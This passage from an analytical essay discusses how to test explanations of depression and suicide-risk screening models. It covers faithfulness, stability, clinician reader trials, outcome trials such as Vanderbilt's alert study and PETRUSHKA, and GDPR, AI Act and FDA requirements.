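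Removal tests share a weakness with SHAP and LIME because they also run the model on unnatural text. The result also depends on how the tester removes a word. On pairs of ordinary sentences, Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.66 when Delaunay deleted words and 0.58 when he replaced them with a placeholder. Since SHAP works by removing inputs, a test that removes them in the same way may give it too high a score. In an interview transcript, changing "I hardly sleep" to "I sleep well" would be better than leaving a gap.

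Another check, called model randomization, replaces some or all of a trained network's parameters with random numbers. This erases what the network learned about depression, so its explanations should look quite different. When Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 for image classifiers, some popular explanation methods highlighted nearly the same parts of a picture whether the network was trained or random. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the picture. A related test retrains the classifier on shuffled labels, so that it fits its training data without learning any real relationship between the inputs and the labels.

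Testers could use the same idea to check language models that turn SHAP values into clinical prose. They would shuffle the values among the inputs and ask for a new paragraph. If low mood and poor sleep still appeared as the main reasons for the score, the language model would be describing depression in general, not the classifier. Failing a randomization test is a strong reason to reject an explanation, but passing doesn't show that the explanation is right, because it can change whenever the model does and still be wrong every time.

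### Repeating the explanation

A chart that highlights sleep this week and fatigue next week is a poor basis for a conversation with a patient, even if each version is faithful. Developers can measure stability by rerunning the explanation method and by retraining the model with new random seeds and on resampled data. They should compare individual patients' charts rather than averages over a dataset, for example by calculating the rank correlation between two versions of one person's chart.

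Some instability comes from using too few altered copies. On ten texts, Delaunay compared explanations based on 512 copies with those based on 1,024. The rank correlation was 0.81 to 0.84 for Kernel SHAP and about 0.79 for LIME. Adding another question to the same request also changed the smallest model's yes-or-no answer for 12% of texts, but almost never changed the next smallest model's answer. A clinic that asks one model about depression and suicide risk together should check whether combining the questions changes the answers.

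Psychologists would also assess the same person again a few days later, a check that machine-learning researchers seldom use. Suppose a patient scores 3 for sleep and 2 for fatigue on Monday, then 2 and 3 on Friday. Her PHQ-9 total is unchanged, and so is the flag, but in the chart that breaks the total down by item, the longest bar may have moved from sleep to fatigue. The chart is less stable than the total because errors in different items partly cancel out only when the items are added together.

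Test developers already know how to calculate what such a chart can support. If people's answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.6 between two assessments, the typical error in one answer is

$$\text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - r} = 1 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.6} \approx 0.63 \text{ points}$$

For two such items with independent errors, the difference has a 95% margin of about 1.75 points, which is more than half the range of a 0-to-3 scale. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the order of the bars on one patient's chart will often mean little.

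The testing *Standards* call for evidence that every subscore people will interpret is reliable, and for evidence supporting the interpretation of differences between scores. A SHAP chart is in effect a profile of subscores, and there seems to be no good reason to hold it to a lower standard. If a chart is too unstable, the developer could combine the items into broader groups, show the margins of error, or leave the chart out. The score itself may still be usable.

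### Testing the reader

A faithful and stable explanation can still make decisions worse, so the next test needs people. Stan and colleagues recommend comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the predictions the same. Otherwise a better result may simply reflect better advice, as it partly did in the experiment with radiologists and GPT-4. The antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues is a good model, because it included a placebo explanation and deliberately wrong recommendations. A similar trial for screening would randomly assign clinicians to one of these conditions:

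- the score alone
- the score with a placebo, such as a fluent paragraph about how the model works in general
- the score with the real explanation.

A placebo could also be an explanation generated for another patient with a similar score. If clinicians did as well with these explanations as with the correct ones, the content of the explanations would not be helping them.

Some of the scores have to be wrong, including both falsely reassuring low scores and false alarms. The main result should be how often clinicians follow correct and incorrect scores, reported separately. Stan and colleagues would also measure time and workload. It would also be worth testing clinicians' understanding with a few questions, such as whether treating the patient's insomnia would lower her risk of depression. The correct answer is that the chart does not show this.

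These trials need more wrong predictions than most have had. Suppose clinicians follow wrong predictions 30% of the time and researchers hope that explanations will reduce this to 20%. The researchers would need about 290 decisions on wrong predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If every clinician sees four wrong predictions, each group needs at least 73 clinicians, and more if some clinicians are consistently easier to mislead than others.

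Written cases cannot show how an explanation changes the questions a clinician asks. Researchers could study this by hiring actors to play patients, as medical schools do, and recording the interviews. If explanations do not improve decisions in such a trial, a clinic should show the score alone, even if its staff like the explanations.

### Trials of whole services

Better decisions help patients only if they lead to something useful. The last test therefore compares outcomes such as symptoms, treatment and self-harm, along with harms such as unnecessary treatment and longer waiting lists.

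*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial of this kind. It tested Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model for six months in neurology clinics that did not routinely screen for suicide risk. When a patient checked in, the model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The estimate was at or above the 2% cut-off in 596 of 7,732 visits. For these visits, the record system randomly selected either an alert that interrupted the clinician or a small notice in the patient's summary panel.

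| | Interrupting alert (289 visits) | Passive notice (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

In the same months of the previous year, clinicians had documented an assessment at 8% of comparable visits. The alert clearly prompted more assessments. But when clinicians with the alert decided to assess, their notes contained no assessment almost half the time, and clinicians with the passive notice documented fewer assessments than the clinics had before the trial.

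Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts. None of the 561 patients had a documented attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the next 30 days, although the average predicted risk of about 3.4% implied about 19 attempts. With no events in a group of that size, the true rate of documented attempts was probably below about 0.5%. Other hospitals may have treated some attempts, and the assessments may have prevented a few, but the model seems to have overestimated risk in these clinics.

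The trial provides no evidence about explanations, because both groups had the same model and the same pop-up text, which clinicians with the passive notice could open by hovering over the notice. It does show that presentation greatly affected how often clinicians did assessments. If one group had seen an explanation in an interrupting alert and the other only a score in the side panel, the explanation would have seemed to increase assessments tenfold. A fair test would interrupt clinicians in both groups and show the explanation to only one.

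Showing an effect on suicide attempts would take a far larger trial. If 0.5% of flagged patients attempt suicide within 30 days and the system halves that rate, a trial needs about 9,400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many would take almost 16 years at the rate these clinics flagged visits, so such trials need several health systems. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a trial across three American health systems, in which sites begin using a suicide-risk model at different times in a random order. Under usual care in those systems, a full assessment normally depends on how a patient answers the PHQ-9 item about thoughts of death and self-harm, so someone who skips the item or denies having such thoughts may get no further attention.

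PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool for choosing antidepressants, has stronger evidence that it helps patients. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery et al., 2025) explains that, for each drug, the tool predicts the patient's symptoms after eight weeks, the chance that she will stop taking it, and her risk of various side effects. The predictions combine data on about 40,000 participants in 130 drug trials with the records of 187,757 English patients who took fluoxetine. The patient says which side effects would bother her most, and the tool ranks the drugs for her to discuss with her clinician. The ranking gives equal weight to symptoms, the chance of stopping and side effects.

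*Decision Tool Reduces Antidepressant Dropout in Major Depressive Disorder*, from HMP Global Learning Network, describes a trial that randomly assigned 540 adults with depression in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom to a decision tool or to usual care.

| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug within 8 weeks | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| Stopped within 8 weeks because of side effects | 9.1% | 15.5% |
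| Average PHQ-9 score at 24 weeks | 7.1 | 9.2 |

About one more patient in ten stayed on treatment. After adjustment, PHQ-9 scores differed by 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 3.1). The PHQ-9 result is less reliable than the result on staying on treatment, because some scores were missing and patients rated their own symptoms knowing whether they had used the tool. Patients might also have been more willing to keep taking a drug because they knew a computer had chosen it specifically for them.

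The trial compared the whole tool with usual care, so it cannot show which part helped. The predictions may have led to better choices, or asking patients about side effects and discussing the options may have been enough. The second possibility should be taken seriously because Ostinelli and colleagues report that the estimates of symptoms on fluoxetine were off by 4.6 points on average in internal tests. To separate the two, another trial could give one group a list based only on general evidence and the patient's preferences. No group saw the same ranking with and without an explanation, so we also don't know whether telling people why a drug came first makes any difference. The trial does show that researchers can measure a decision tool's benefit to patients without determining how well anyone understands it.

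### What the law requires

Developers in mental health have paid little attention to legal requirements. Only six of the 35 studies that Kandeel and colleagues reviewed addressed legal or regulatory compliance.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such a decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In case C-203/22, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual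 explanation, might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

The ruling is relevant mainly to the test of the explanation, because an account of some other procedure would not describe the one the company applied. For the reader test, it requires only that the person can understand the account, not that she decides better with it. The right would probably cover a clinic whose software closes a referral whenever the score is low. It may not cover one where a flag only leads to an interview and a clinician then decides for herself. But the Court had ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it, so a clinic might still be covered if its clinician simply approves every output.

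Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision significantly affects them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the explanation must cover the system's role in a human decision, a SHAP chart alone would not satisfy the article. The article is relevant to the test of the explanation and, because the explanation must be "clear", to a small part of the reader test.

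The right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software for selecting job applicants or triaging emergency patients. Many depression screens would count as high-risk because they are medical devices, which the Act handles separately, and Article 86 does not cover those unless they are also on the list. Under the Act's general timetable, the right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern the listed systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the right is hard to use until the definition it depends on is in force.

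US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The exemption does not cover apps that advise patients directly, or software that analyses medical images or signals such as recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

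The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The condition therefore relates to the test of the score, through the validation results, and to the test of the explanation, since a clinician cannot review the real basis of a recommendation from a false account of it. It is closest to the reader test, because it concerns what a clinician can do with the information. But the statute does not require a developer to show that clinicians who can review the basis of recommendations reject more of the wrong ones.
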